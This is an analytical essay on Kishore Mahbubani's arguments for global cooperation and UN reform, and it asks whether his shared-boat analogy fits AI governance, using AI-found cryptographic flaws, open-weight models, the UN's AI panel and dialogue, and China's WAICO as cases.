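# Kishore Mahbubani on AI, global cooperation and the United Nations

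## What did Mahbubani argue in "The Great Convergence"?

Kishore Mahbubani is a Singaporean diplomat and writer on world order. He argues that all countries now share one "global village" and need stronger common institutions to look after it. He uses the phrase for a world so interdependent that no country can shut out the problems of others. He makes this argument most fully in his book *The Great Convergence: Asia, the West, and the Logic of One World* (2013). He wrote it before diplomats were concerned with AI, and its main examples come from finance, disease and climate.

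Mahbubani writes as someone who represented a small state, Singapore, in institutions that large states dominate. He spent 33 years in its foreign service, according to the biography *About Kishore Mahbubani*, and was ambassador to the United Nations from 1984 to 1989 and from 1998 to 2004. He was president of the Security Council, whose decisions bind every UN member state, in January 2001 and May 2002. From 2004 to 2017 he was the founding dean of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore.

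### The convergence thesis

Mahbubani uses "convergence" to mean that living standards, interests and aspirations in the West and the rest of the world are growing more alike. He attributes this to four forces, which Ossoff (2013), in *Book Review*, lists as environmental, economic, technological and aspirational. The first three tie countries together whether or not their people agree. Mahbubani (2012), in *The Global Village has Arrived*, pointed out that the number of mobile phones rose from 11 million in 1990 to 5.6 billion in 2011, that a small economy like Greece could frighten markets everywhere, and that one airline passenger can infect thousands of people with flu.

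The bolder part of Mahbubani's argument concerns people's aspirations. In *Book Excerpt*, a chapter reprinted by the Asia Society, he argued that once material aspirations outweigh religious and ideological ones, common interests will move most people to work together. He applied this to a hard case, India and Pakistan, where income per head rose from $80 in both countries in 1960 to $1,500 in India and $1,000 in Pakistan by 2010. In a survey he cited, 74 per cent of Indians and 70 per cent of Pakistanis wanted peaceful relations. He expected people to keep their own gods, foods and marriage customs while coming to agree on some fundamental values, and his best example was the rule of law. According to the review essay *Western Pessimism, Asian Optimism* (2014), he also saw five norms spreading among governments: modern science, logical reasoning, free-market economics, a changed social contract,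 and multilateralism, which means making rules through institutions open to many states.

Most of his evidence is about welfare. In *The Great Convergence*, a 2013 Carnegie Council talk in New York, he said that wars between states had killed about 500,000 people a year in 1950 and now killed 30,000. (In a lecture at Cornell University that year, he gave 30,000 as the figure for all conflicts.) He also said that the world was about to meet the UN goal of halving poverty by 2015. He predicted that Asia's middle class would grow from 500 million people to 1.75 billion by 2020, a figure he used at nearly every stop on his book tour.

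These numbers show people growing richer and, up to 2013, safer, but they are weak evidence of whether governments were coming to agree. Emmerson (2013), in *Kishore's World*, complained that the book never defines convergence, which could mean poor countries catching up with rich ones or the two meeting in the middle, and could end in global governance, global government or a global culture. The complaint matters because the thesis uses good data on incomes to support claims about values, for which there are hardly any data.

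### One boat, 193 cabins

The case for common institutions rests on an analogy that Mahbubani has repeated for more than a decade. In the book's introduction, which Policy Options reprinted, the steps are these:

1. Before modern globalisation, countries were like a flotilla of more than a hundred separate boats. They needed rules to prevent collisions and to help them cooperate when they wished, and the order of 1945 supplied such rules.
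2. Today the world's people live in 193 separate cabins on one boat.
3. Harm in one cabin reaches the others, and no cabin can detach itself.
4. Each cabin has a captain and crew responsible for that cabin alone. The boat as a whole has neither.
5. Nobody would willingly sail into storms without a capable captain and crew.

Mahbubani concludes that the boat needs shared management because its passengers face common dangers. This argument would hold even if they had nothing else in common and disliked one another. Convergence is the book's separate reason for expecting them to agree on a crew.

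Mahbubani gives different answers about what the "captain" would be. In the introduction he writes that common sense calls for "a global government of some sort", but he considers it out of reach because voters are not ready for it and the world will have to manage with imperfect solutions for a century or more. In an article for the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2013), he rules out global government for this generation and the next. He calls instead for "global governance", meaning shared rules and institutions among states that remain sovereign, and the "captain" at the end of the article is a strong UN Secretary-General. In his Cornell lecture, published as *The Great Convergence* (Mahbubani, 2013), he uses a different image and says that a global village needs a village council.

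Some reviewers thought Mahbubani wanted a world state. Coffey (2013), a former State Department official, described the proposal as global government with mandatory powers in a hostile review titled *The Great Convergence*. Mcculloch (2014), in a review also titled *The Great Convergence*, read the practical reforms as steps towards a world federation. They had grounds for this, since Mahbubani does treat global government as the logical end point. But the programme he put forward, chiefly better funding for UN agencies and a larger Security Council, would leave all 193 national governments in place. It also falls short of his own captain analogy, because neither a Secretary-General nor a village council can give orders as a captain does.

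One of Mahbubani's success stories suggests that countries may not always need a central authority to solve shared problems. In 1987 a group of states signed the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Mahbubani describes it as an imperfect solution that worked. Like the rules countries made when they were less interdependent, it relied on agreement between governments.

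### The financial crisis and Covid-19

Mahbubani's main example is the 2008 financial crisis. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and within months the crisis had spread through the world economy. On 2 April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, met in London and agreed on a $1.1 trillion stimulus. Mahbubani writes that voters had chosen these leaders to look after their own countries' cabins, but the leaders saw that they could not save the cabins without saving the boat, and for that moment the meeting "functioned like a global government". He judged every later G20 summit a failure, and told the Carnegie Council that people rush to the bridge in a crisis but go back to their cabins when it has passed.

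Azad Singh Bali, a doctoral student at Mahbubani's own school, doubted this account. In the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *The Great Convergence* (2013), he called it "a giant leap of faith" to say that the G20 had saved the world. He argued that central banks in rich countries had eased monetary policy on a large scale outside the G20 framework, and that governments had done what their own economies required. If Bali is right, the episode shows countries acting separately at the same time, which falls well short of global governance.

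Liechtenstein's ambassador to the UN raised a further difficulty at the Carnegie Council. In 2009 all countries were at risk together, but climate change may submerge some countries while others expect to lose little, or even to gain for a time. The ambassador asked whether they were really in the same boat. Mahbubani granted that the harm would be unequal but answered that nobody can know in advance who will lose. He pointed out that New York had just suffered badly, and said that when a boat sinks, its top deck sinks too. This reply is only partly convincing. Uncertainty gives every government a reason to be careful, but a government that expects slight losses still has less reason to contribute than one that expects its country to be submerged. Mahbubani seems to have recognized this, since he added that richer countries would have to make the larger sacrifice.

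Covid-19 fits the analogy better than finance does, at least on contagion. In 2013 Mahbubani warned that new pandemics would come and that they "don't carry passports". In *Passing the torch*, an October essay, Mahbubani (2025) turns the boat into a cruise ship. Passengers in a few cabins have a highly contagious disease that can travel through the air ducts. Nobody can detach their cabin and leave, so the passengers must prevent outbreaks everywhere on board, in third class as well as first. The picture slightly overstates the case, since New Zealand kept the virus almost entirely out for more than a year by closing its border, though the disease eventually arrived there too.

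By Mahbubani's own account, governments' conduct during the pandemic was mixed. Western governments were slow to share vaccines with poorer countries, and the G7, a group of rich democracies, pledged 870 million doses only in June 2021. Before then, China, the European Union, India and Russia had supplied most vaccine exports. The EU's doses went largely to other developed countries, while those of the other three went mainly to developing ones, and Mahbubani finds hope in the generosity of China and India. The pandemic bore out the claim that harm spreads from country to country. It lends less support to the claim that a bad enough crisis will lead countries to act together, since he describes single governments helping other countries, not a joint effort like the one he saw in London in 2009.

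### From "we need it" to "it will come"

Reviewers had objected to that gap from the start. At Harvard in February 2013, Mahbubani called it "inevitable" that leaders would have to come together if the world's problems were to be solved (Hoagland, 2013, *Dean Mahbubani Discusses His Book's One World Logic at HKS*). This mixes up a prediction with a condition, because even if leaders must cooperate to solve a problem, they may still leave it unsolved.

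Jonathan Ossoff, then a master's student and later a US senator, said the book had a "missing link" because Mahbubani urges politicians to put the world economy first but never says what would make them do so when their voters want something else. Stuenkel (2014), in *Book review*, asked whether any great power had ever given up an institutional privilege without losing a war. He also compared the book with *The Great Illusion*, in which the British writer Norman Angell argued, shortly before the First World War, that economic ties had changed the logic of war and, above all, that conquest was no longer profitable. Angell may well have been right, but the war came anyway, which makes the comparison more awkward for Mahbubani than if Angell had been wrong.

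Audiences kept bringing up Angell, and Mahbubani would answer that the spirit of the age had changed. In 1911 young men from Oxford and Cambridge thought it honourable to fight, whereas the new middle classes of China and India want their children to get into Harvard or Yale. In *The Rise of Global Civilization*, he described himself to Merry as a down-to-earth realist and said that middle classes everywhere regard war as stupid. Stuenkel found this argument elitist and pointed out that most governing elites never studied at such universities, and that those who did still answer to people at home. In *Governing the global village*, Pai (2013) objected to the idea of a shared boat. He wrote that people "want to be on their own boats" and that earlier visions of one world, including that of India's first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had failed for the same reason.

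The critics were, if anything, harsher about shared values. Ossoff thought the talk of common norms played down disagreement among the powers about individual rights, political freedom and the state's role in the economy. Emmerson pointed out that Mahbubani wanted the UN General Assembly to speak for seven billion people, although the monitoring group Freedom House rated 104 of the 193 member states as not free or only partly free. The Harvard scholar Stephen Walt asked whether American military power was partly responsible for the peace that Mahbubani credited to convergence. *Western Pessimism, Asian Optimism* was much more favorable and recommended reading the book twice, but it also called for more on what China, India and other rising powers would have to change.

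### How the predictions turned out

Some of Mahbubani's optimism was justified. The world met the UN poverty goal. He also put the risk of a great-power war at close to nil at the book's Washington launch, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Great Convergence* (2013). Read narrowly, that still holds, because no two great powers have fought each other directly.

His broader expectation that war between states was a "sunset industry" has not held up well. Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and India and Pakistan exchanged missile and drone strikes in May 2025. At Cornell he had said that tension between the United States and China was falling and that their deep economic ties would help to contain it, but the two countries began a trade war in 2018. Danny Quah, the economist who succeeded him as dean, now argues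 that more trade ties would only fracture the world further (Quah, 2026). Mahbubani had also hoped for a stronger European Union, but Britain voted to leave it in 2016. By March 2025 he was calling the EU "geopolitically incompetent" in The Irish Times' *Trump proves topical at tropical gathering on Chinese island* (2025), though he still wanted it to stand up for multilateral institutions.

Results have fallen furthest short of Mahbubani's hopes in international institutions. He had urged Western governments to stop weakening the UN for their own good. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of every international organisation the United States belongs to (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). His administration also decided to leave the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, a decision *Passing the torch* calls "shocking" because it endangers Americans as much as everyone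 else. In January 2026, according to GZERO Media's *Can the UN survive what comes next?* (2026), Trump told the government to stop taking part in or funding 31 UN entities. Washington still supports some UN functions but lets others wither, a policy that Patrick and Zaritsky (2026), in *The UN Isn’t Declining. It’s Decomposing*, see as pulling the organisation apart.

In 2013 Mahbubani said that Western policy was running on "autopilot", a habit left over from the years of Western dominance. He admitted that he had not solved the puzzle of why such rational societies kept damaging institutions they need. Habit may explain two decades of thin budgets, but it cannot explain the orders of 2025 and 2026, which were deliberate. His own story about the G20 offers a better explanation, which is that elected leaders will put their own countries first unless they can see a shared danger arriving.

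More recently, he has looked elsewhere for global leadership. *Passing the torch* proposes that China and India take over leadership in global health, though it concedes that the two have trusted each other little since their border clash of June 2020. He has also moved away from part of the 2013 thesis. In *The West was never the whole world. It's time to move on*, Mahbubani (2026) argues that one error of Western social science is the belief that the world is converging on common tastes and aspirations. He describes a "multi-civilisational" world in which China and India modernise while becoming less Western. The boat analogy can still hold, because it needs only shared danger, but his confidence that the passengers would agree on a crew depended on shared aspirations.

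## What has he said about AI, and does the boat analogy fit it?

Mahbubani has said very little in public about AI. Of his articles, talks and interviews from 2023 to 2026, only one seems to discuss it in any substance, and only for a few sentences. He was speaking to China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, during the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference on the island of Hainan. Wang (2025) reported in *Scholar* on 2 April that Mahbubani said the United States had been confident that nobody, "and certainly not China", could catch up with it in AI, because it had restricted exports of the most advanced chips. He was particularly impressed that DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had drawn level with American models so fast. (Its models had helped set off a trillion-dollar sell-off in US markets earlier that year, according to Fortune (2025).) He also warned that AI would disrupt domestic societies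 and international relations, which he said made dialogue between China and the United States important.

Only the remark about American confidence is a direct quotation. The newspaper paraphrased the warning and the call for dialogue in an article whose theme was that Washington would be wise to cooperate with Beijing, so the emphasis may be partly the paper's own.

The other sources contain less about his views on AI. On 28 August 2025 he spoke at a seminar in Shenzhen, where he "shared profound insights on artificial intelligence", according to Shenzhen Government Online's *From Poverty to Prominence* (2025), which does not report them. He also took part in a public dialogue in Singapore on how AI is changing the balance of power, but the notice of it, Parag Khanna's *AI, Power, and Progress*, describes only what Khanna, a writer on geopolitics, said. In *GBA* (2025), an essay of 29 December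 on southern China's manufacturing cities, Mahbubani mentions a start-up that makes optical inspection equipment "using AI" but makes no claim about the technology.

AI does not come up in several places where a reader might expect it, including his October 2025 essay on health, his May 2026 article on the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, and his Bloomberg interview that month, *China Can No Longer Be Stopped* (2026). It is also absent from two long conversations that The Singju Post transcribed a month apart (2025, 2026), which cover Europe, Taiwan, tariffs and Singapore's founders.

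### Technology as a tool, not a danger

Mahbubani came closest to applying the boat analogy to technology in a speech on the opening day of the technology fair BEYOND Expo (Mahbubani, 2023). He said one of four certainties about the future was that science and technology would continue to advance, though he added that he was no expert and had not understood a word of an earlier talk on quantum physics. The one great uncertainty, he said, was whether humanity would be wise enough to use its knowledge to save the planet, and at this point he brought up the boat's 193 cabins. He treated technology as something the passengers can use to keep the boat afloat, and did not suggest that it might also help to sink it.

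His list of shared dangers has hardly changed since 2013. In Current Affairs' *Kishore Mahbubani on China’s Rise, America’s Dysfunction, and the Need for Cooperation*, an interview from Trump's second term, the dangers are climate change, pandemics and financial crises. He mentions pilotless jets, but as a way for the Pentagon to save money. At a debate in New York in March 2024, which The Singju Post (2024) transcribed, he asked the United States and China to press "the pause button" on their contest for the sake of the climate. The only sign of a longer list is in a summary of a lecture he gave at the University of Hong Kong, published by HKU CCCW, the university's centre for the study of China. It lists "technology governance" with climate action and development finance among the problems on which he wanted East and West to cooperate. The phrase could cover AI, though it could equally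 mean data or chips.

His comments to China Daily rest mostly on another argument he often makes, that the United States cannot stop China's rise and would do better to work with China. He told Current Affairs that American limits on chip sales had failed, since China's share of the semiconductor market had gone from 10 to 50 per cent (he did not say which part of the market he meant), while American firms had lost the revenue that pays for their research. In December 2025 he again called attempts to hold back Chinese technology futile, according to *Mahbubani* (2025), a summary by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. This argument would favour cooperation even if AI were harmless. The boat analogy is about danger that nobody can escape, and he does not seem to have applied it to AI in print, so any judgement of how well it fits is an inference from his reasoning, and he might not agree with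 it.

### Three conditions and a broken lock

The boat analogy fits only if harm crosses borders, no state can insulate itself, and no existing body already manages the whole problem. AI has too many uses to meet or fail these conditions as a whole. A government that lets a faulty program decide who receives welfare payments hurts its own citizens and can switch the program off. Some of the disruption within societies that Mahbubani spoke of at Boao may be of this kind, and a country can deal with it on its own. Other harms cross borders. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 that AI safety needs coordinated international action for this reason.

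A recent case in cryptography is specific enough to test the analogy. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret and proves that software updates are genuine. Most countries rely on the same few standards, each based on a problem that nobody is supposed to be able to solve quickly. In late 2026 AI systems found weaknesses in some of this cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies, told the US government about the weaknesses and said they posed no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

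The case meets the condition about borders more fully than a pandemic does. A virus has to spread from one country to the next, whereas a flaw in a common standard is present in all 193 countries from the start. Anyone who learns to exploit it in one country can exploit it in the others. Nobody has yet reported an attack that uses the new findings, so the harm is still only potential.

A state can partly insulate itself by replacing old cryptographic methods with newer ones, and a rich country with a capable security agency will manage this years before a poor one. But replacement does not protect messages that a foreign service has already copied and stored until it can read them. National ciphers, which China and Russia both have, are no sure protection either. They help against a flaw in someone else's design, but not against one in mathematics that the designs share, and a bank that deals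 with foreign banks must still use a method that both sides understand. The remaining hope is secrecy, but the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against relying on it in a December 2026 essay, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She wants careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

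The condition that nobody manages the whole is only half met, because cryptography already has something like a crew. The US standards agency, NIST, publishes methods that much of the world adopts by choice, after researchers from many countries have tried to break them. One cabin does this job for the whole boat without a captain or a treaty, and the arrangement has worked tolerably well for decades. But nobody has the authority to decide who hears about a new flaw, or to make governments replace old software. In this case two companies decided whom to tell, and no international rule obliged them to inform the other 192 UN member states. In the 2024 debate Mahbubani called the United States and China "price makers" in world politics and countries like his own "price takers". Most countries are price takers in cryptography too, since they depend on others even to learn that their encryption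 is flawed.

Every captain in Mahbubani's boat analogy is a government, so companies have no place in it. When he does write about the big technology firms, as in *American at 250* (Mahbubani, 2026), he presents them as proof of American vitality and does not ask who should supervise them. (He says that none of the seven largest existed when the Cold War ended, but Apple and Microsoft did.) An analogy for AI that omitted companies would leave out the people who learned of the danger first.

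A deeper problem with the boat analogy is that one country can gain from the danger AI creates. A leak in the hull helps none of the passengers, but a flaw in every lock is very useful to a passenger who knows about it. Intelligence agencies have long collected such flaws to read other countries' messages. A country may happen to gain from climate change, but with AI the gain can be the reason for building the dangerous thing. Fear of a common loss is therefore a weaker motive for cooperation on AI than it is in his examples.

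### Where AI differs from a pandemic

Mahbubani's pandemic argument depends on nobody knowing where the next outbreak will begin, since a virus can pass from an animal to a farmer in any country. But frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, comes from a few known developers in two of the boat's cabins, the United States and China. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models, Chinese developers are some months behind, and hardly anyone else can pay for the chips and data centres.

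Washington and Beijing could therefore cover much of the risk without the other 191 governments if they agreed on how to test such models and whom to keep away from the most dangerous ones. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, from the Asia Research Institute in Singapore, where Mahbubani is a fellow, says that the two countries appear to be exploring guardrails of this sort. Its reasoning is close to his, since it expects self-preservation to bring rivals together where formal regulation fails, but it relies on cooperation between two powerful countries rather than among all countries. The legal scholar Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, likewise argues that neither country can deal with AI's risks fully on its own. That gives each a good reason to want the other's help, but little reason to want the help of a small country such as Liechtenstein.

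UN Secretary-General António Guterres takes the opposite view. In Shanghai in July 2026, he said that a handful of countries or companies must not govern AI, and that technology which will shape humanity's future "must be shaped by all of humanity", according to UN News' *Guterres* (2026). His main worry there was that AI would widen inequality between countries. This is a serious argument for giving everyone a voice, but it is about fairness. It would hold even if two governments could make AI perfectly safe, so it cannot show that they would fail to do so.

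### How open-weight models change the picture

A better reply on safety is that powerful AI will not stay with the few who have it now. Some developers publish their models' weights, the trained parameters, so that anyone can run or change the models. The best of these open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest closed models by months. Once the weights are public, a user with suitable hardware can copy them, run them where the developer cannot see, and train away the model's refusals to help with harmful requests. The developer cannot recall the copies. An ability that two governments had agreed to guard could then turn up in any cabin of the boat, and in that respect AI would begin to resemble a pandemic.

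Mahbubani's one real statement on AI lends this some support, because his point about DeepSeek was that a lead that looked safe had quickly vanished. But China had an enormous economy and many engineers to help it catch up, so we cannot infer much from its success about whether Peru or Kenya could build a frontier model. They would not have to build one, however, if they could download it.

Many governments want that, which is another way the comparison with disease fails. No country wants a virus, but Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in July 2025 that innovations such as DeepSeek were "very welcome" because they bring down costs, Fortune reported. Singapore also sees the danger. In May 2026 it hosted a meeting of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, who agreed on research priorities that include reducing the risks of open-weight models, according to GovInsider's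 *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*. A rule against publishing weights would protect small states from some attacks but also make them more dependent on a few foreign companies, so they have good reason to want a say in the decision.

The spread of these models is a weaker reason to include everyone in control at the source than it first seems. Only a small number of developers can decide to publish the weights of a powerful model, and most of them are in the United States or China, so a deal between those two countries could cover publication as well as training. The deal would have to include other countries if they learned to build comparable models. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had to widen in a similar way. A few industrial countries made most of the harmful chemicals in 1987, but China and India, whose output was set to grow, joined only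 after the richer members agreed in 1990 to help pay for substitutes.

The case is much stronger for defence. No agreement between two governments can replace outdated encryption in a hospital in Nairobi or a bank in Lima, and a criminal with a downloaded model will look for systems that nobody has repaired. Everyone else could make those repairs in the months between a discovery at a leading company and the release of an open-weight model that can repeat it, provided someone tells them.

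## Who does he think should write global rules, and what would that mean for AI?

Mahbubani wants global rules to come from the United Nations, mainly for reasons of legitimacy. About 12 per cent of the world's people live in the West and 88 per cent outside it. In *Keeping the ship on course*, Mahbubani (2012) argued that no democracy would take the vote away from 88 per cent of its citizens, and that the world should not do so either. He opened a 2026 essay, *The West has become a lonely, narcissistic civilization*, with the same two figures.

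His usual examples are two lenders to governments. By custom a European runs the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and an American runs the World Bank. The G20 leaders promised in London in 2009 to fill both posts on merit. Mahbubani (2023), in *The Global South*, complained that they had not kept the promise 14 years later, and that China had 6 per cent of the votes in the IMF with 18 per cent of the world's output. (He also gave the European Union 40 per cent of the permanent seats on the Security Council, which stopped being true when Britain left the EU in 2020.)

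Each government has one vote in the UN General Assembly, whatever its population, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with 1.4 billion. The fact that 88 per cent of people live outside the West is a good argument against Western control of the IMF, but it does not show that the UN represents them.

Mahbubani's more practical argument is stronger. In *Why We – Especially the West – Need the UN Development System* (2013), a briefing for a project on UN reform, he pointed out that developing countries usually let in WHO staff during an epidemic but might hesitate to admit the World Bank or the Gates Foundation. They trust the WHO to defend everyone's interests. He argued that the G7 lacks that trust, and that even the more representative G20 has no mandate or standing in international law. On this view, legitimacy gives investigators access. It is not always enough,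 since China kept the WHO team studying the origins of Covid-19 waiting until January 2021 and then withheld raw data on early patients.

### Budgets and appointments

Mahbubani says that UN bodies are weak "by design", and that Western governments, led by Washington, are mostly responsible. By his account, Washington and Moscow disagreed about nearly everything during the Cold War, but both wanted pliable secretaries-general such as Kurt Waldheim and pushed them to sideline officials who showed any independence.

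UN agencies get some of their money from assessed contributions, which member states owe according to their ability to pay, and some from voluntary contributions, which donors give for purposes they choose. Mahbubani also argues that Western donors held down the assessed contributions because they could not control how the agencies spent them.

His main example is the WHO. Mahbubani (2020) wrote in *Can humanity make U-turns?* that mandatory funding fell from 62 per cent of its budget in 1970–71 to 18 per cent in 2017. His 2013 briefing gave 72 per cent for 1970–71 and 28 per cent for 2006–07. The two figures for 1970–71 conflict, but on either one the WHO went from relying mostly on mandatory contributions to relying mostly on voluntary donations. This matters because the agency cannot offer scientists a career on money that donors may withdraw the next year. Meanwhile, the World Bank, which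 Western governments control, raised its lending for health from about half of the WHO's budget in 1984 to more than two and a half times that budget in 1996.

He makes the same complaint about the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants and checks that nobody diverts their fuel to weapons. He sat on a commission on the agency's future and was shocked to learn that donors had refused to let its budget grow, despite all the talk of proliferation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He wrote that good inspectors will stay only if they get good pay and a career for life.

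His figures for the UN as a whole are less damning than he suggests. The core budget grew 41-fold between 1960 and 2010, while the world economy grew 47-fold and the US federal budget 36-fold. (He puts the UN's share of the world economy in 2010 at 0.0037 per cent, but his own totals give about 0.0043.) Since the budget nearly kept pace, his complaint has to rest on the claim that the UN's work grew faster than its budget. The sums are small, though. He compares the $1.74 billion a year that the UN's core offices cost with the $1.5 billion that New York City spends on its fire department.

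He has given different accounts of whether the donors meant to do harm. In 2013 he called their actions strategic, but in 2020 he blamed "bean counters" who wanted to save money, while adding that donors also liked to steer the WHO towards their own concerns. In 2022 the WHO's members began part of the U-turn he had asked for, agreeing to raise their dues in stages until these cover half of the core budget. The United States, which owed the largest share, later decided to leave.

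### The 7-7-7 formula

Mahbubani does not want to abolish the privileges of great powers. In his 2012 column he called it wise of the UN's founders to give them a veto in the Security Council, because it gave them a stake in keeping the organisation alive, which the League of Nations had lacked. He objects that the veto belongs to the great powers of 1945. His plan would enlarge the Council from 15 members to 21, in three groups of seven:

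- Seven permanent members would keep the veto. In return they would have to contribute more money and logistics to peacekeeping than other countries, according to *7-7-7 is the magic number if the West doesn't want to die* (2013), an article about the plan.
- Seven semi-permanent members, without a veto, would come from a pool of 28 countries that take turns. Each would sit for two years in every eight.
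- Seven elected members, also without a veto, would come from small and medium-sized states.

Mahbubani says reform of the Council has stalled because every candidate for a permanent seat has a neighbour that would lose out. His examples are India's neighbour Pakistan, Brazil's neighbour Argentina, and Nigeria's neighbour Egypt. Semi-permanent seats would guarantee these neighbours a turn on the Council, so they would have less reason to object.

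But adding India, Brazil and Nigeria to the present five would make eight permanent members, one too many, so at least one of the five would have to give up or share its seat. Any of them can block the necessary amendment to the UN Charter, and the same five still hold the permanent seats today.

He does not expect one country to take charge either. In April 2024 he discussed who might lead with Danny Quah, at a National University of Singapore (NUS) event for donors. Mahbubani doubted that the United States, Europe or China would do it. He said that the poorer half of Americans had made little progress in 30 years, that Europe could not sustain its welfare states, and that China was still a long way from providing global governance. Quah suggested looking to successful small states, arguing that the world needs ideas and institutions from cooperation, which have little to do with armies.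 Mahbubani answered that great powers always drive international relations, and that geopolitics makes countries do the wrong thing even when it goes against economic common sense.

That answer is hard to reconcile with his hopes for the UN. If great powers always decide, a UN body can do only what they allow. He had also just explained why none of those powers was likely to lead.

### The UN's panel and dialogue on AI

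Mahbubani does not seem to have commented on any of the bodies that now deal with AI. His standards for other institutions are clear enough to apply to these bodies, though the conclusions are inferences. He wants institutions to give every country a seat, give great powers a reason to stay, bind those powers to the rules too, and have dependable funding.

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies for AI. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year mandate, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. In its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, the panel warned that by the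 time the evidence about AI is clear it may be too late to act. Bengio said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

The panel does well by Mahbubani's standards, within its limited role. A ministry in Nairobi can read the same assessment as one in Washington, and scientists from Kenya's region helped write it. But the panel has no field staff like those of the WHO and the IAEA, and no right to enter laboratories.

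The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting open to all member states, companies and civil society. El Salvador and Estonia chaired its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, an arrangement closer to Quah's idea of small-state leadership than to Mahbubani's. With delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, it had a better claim to represent the 88 per cent than any earlier forum on AI.

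Their governments' priorities differ from those of many safety researchers. In the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with computing power, skills and institutions, while most other groups put safety first. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a piece by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, concluded that access to AI was the one recurring theme that could produce real commitments. It found very little in the statements about where governments might work to stop AI from endangering peace or security. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules grounded in human rights, but the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention them. A more representative body may therefore write fairer rules on access to AI without setting stricter limits on what AI may do.

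The UN is also slow. The dialogue next meets on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, the last session under its present mandate. Its new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to seek "common understandings" on priorities in time for a UN review in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The scientific panel estimates that the length of the software tasks AI agents can manage doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it will grow roughly three- to sixfold between the two sessions.

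Mahbubani has no reply on record about the speed of AI. The closest he comes is praising the WHO's work on SARS in 2003, when it quickly brought scientists around the world together to identify and sequence the virus. This is a fair point about standing agencies, which can move fast once they have staff and a mandate. But the WHO was more than fifty years old by then, and AI has no such agency.

Mahbubani has two answers to the objection that powerful states can ignore the UN. He argues that the veto keeps them in it, and he appeals to their self-interest with an argument borrowed from Bill Clinton, who told Americans in 2003 to prepare for a time when they would no longer be the only superpower. Mahbubani predicted in 2012 that China's economy would overtake America's by 2016, measured by purchasing power, and he was about right.

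The appeal is much less persuasive for AI. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to the panel, and a government that expects to stay ahead has little reason to write rules for a time when it no longer is. The US government sent a White House adviser to Geneva to speak about adoption and economic growth. Specialists at a Brookings meeting later that month doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantial on AI unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem.

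### Is WAICO another bloc?

China has meanwhile set up its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. WAICO is outside the UN system, and its members include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia (China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026)). No Western country joined. UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing and the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of a plan President Xi had proposed in 2023 (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

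China denies that it is bypassing the UN. In New York in September 2025, its deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI and said he hoped WAICO and the Global Dialogue would reinforce each other (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). WAICO's founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

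Ten days before Ma spoke, Mahbubani told an audience in New York by video that countries should "build on the one that we have" instead of creating a new institution from scratch, according to *Major powers called on to 'recommit' to United Nations* (Zhu, 2025). That position is awkward for Beijing, which had already proposed WAICO that July, though he does not seem to have said whether WAICO was the sort of new institution he meant. In the same talk, he praised China for its Global Governance Initiative, a broader set of proposals for reforming world order.

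By the standards of Mahbubani's writing, WAICO is a bloc, because its founders make up only 15 per cent of the UN's members. The absence of the West counts against it even more, since he has never argued that the 88 per cent of the world's people who live outside the West should govern without the rest. In 2013 he told Western readers that they were becoming a minority in the global village and would need strong common institutions to protect them. He said he knew this from experience, as a Sindhi within the Indian minority of a mostly Chinese country. An organisation with no Western members cannot give the West that protection, and it gives the United States no stake in its success. WAICO has a founding treaty, which the G20 lacks. It could come closer to his standard by admitting Western members and choosing its head on merit, since a director who was always Chinese would repeat the custom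 he attacks at the IMF.

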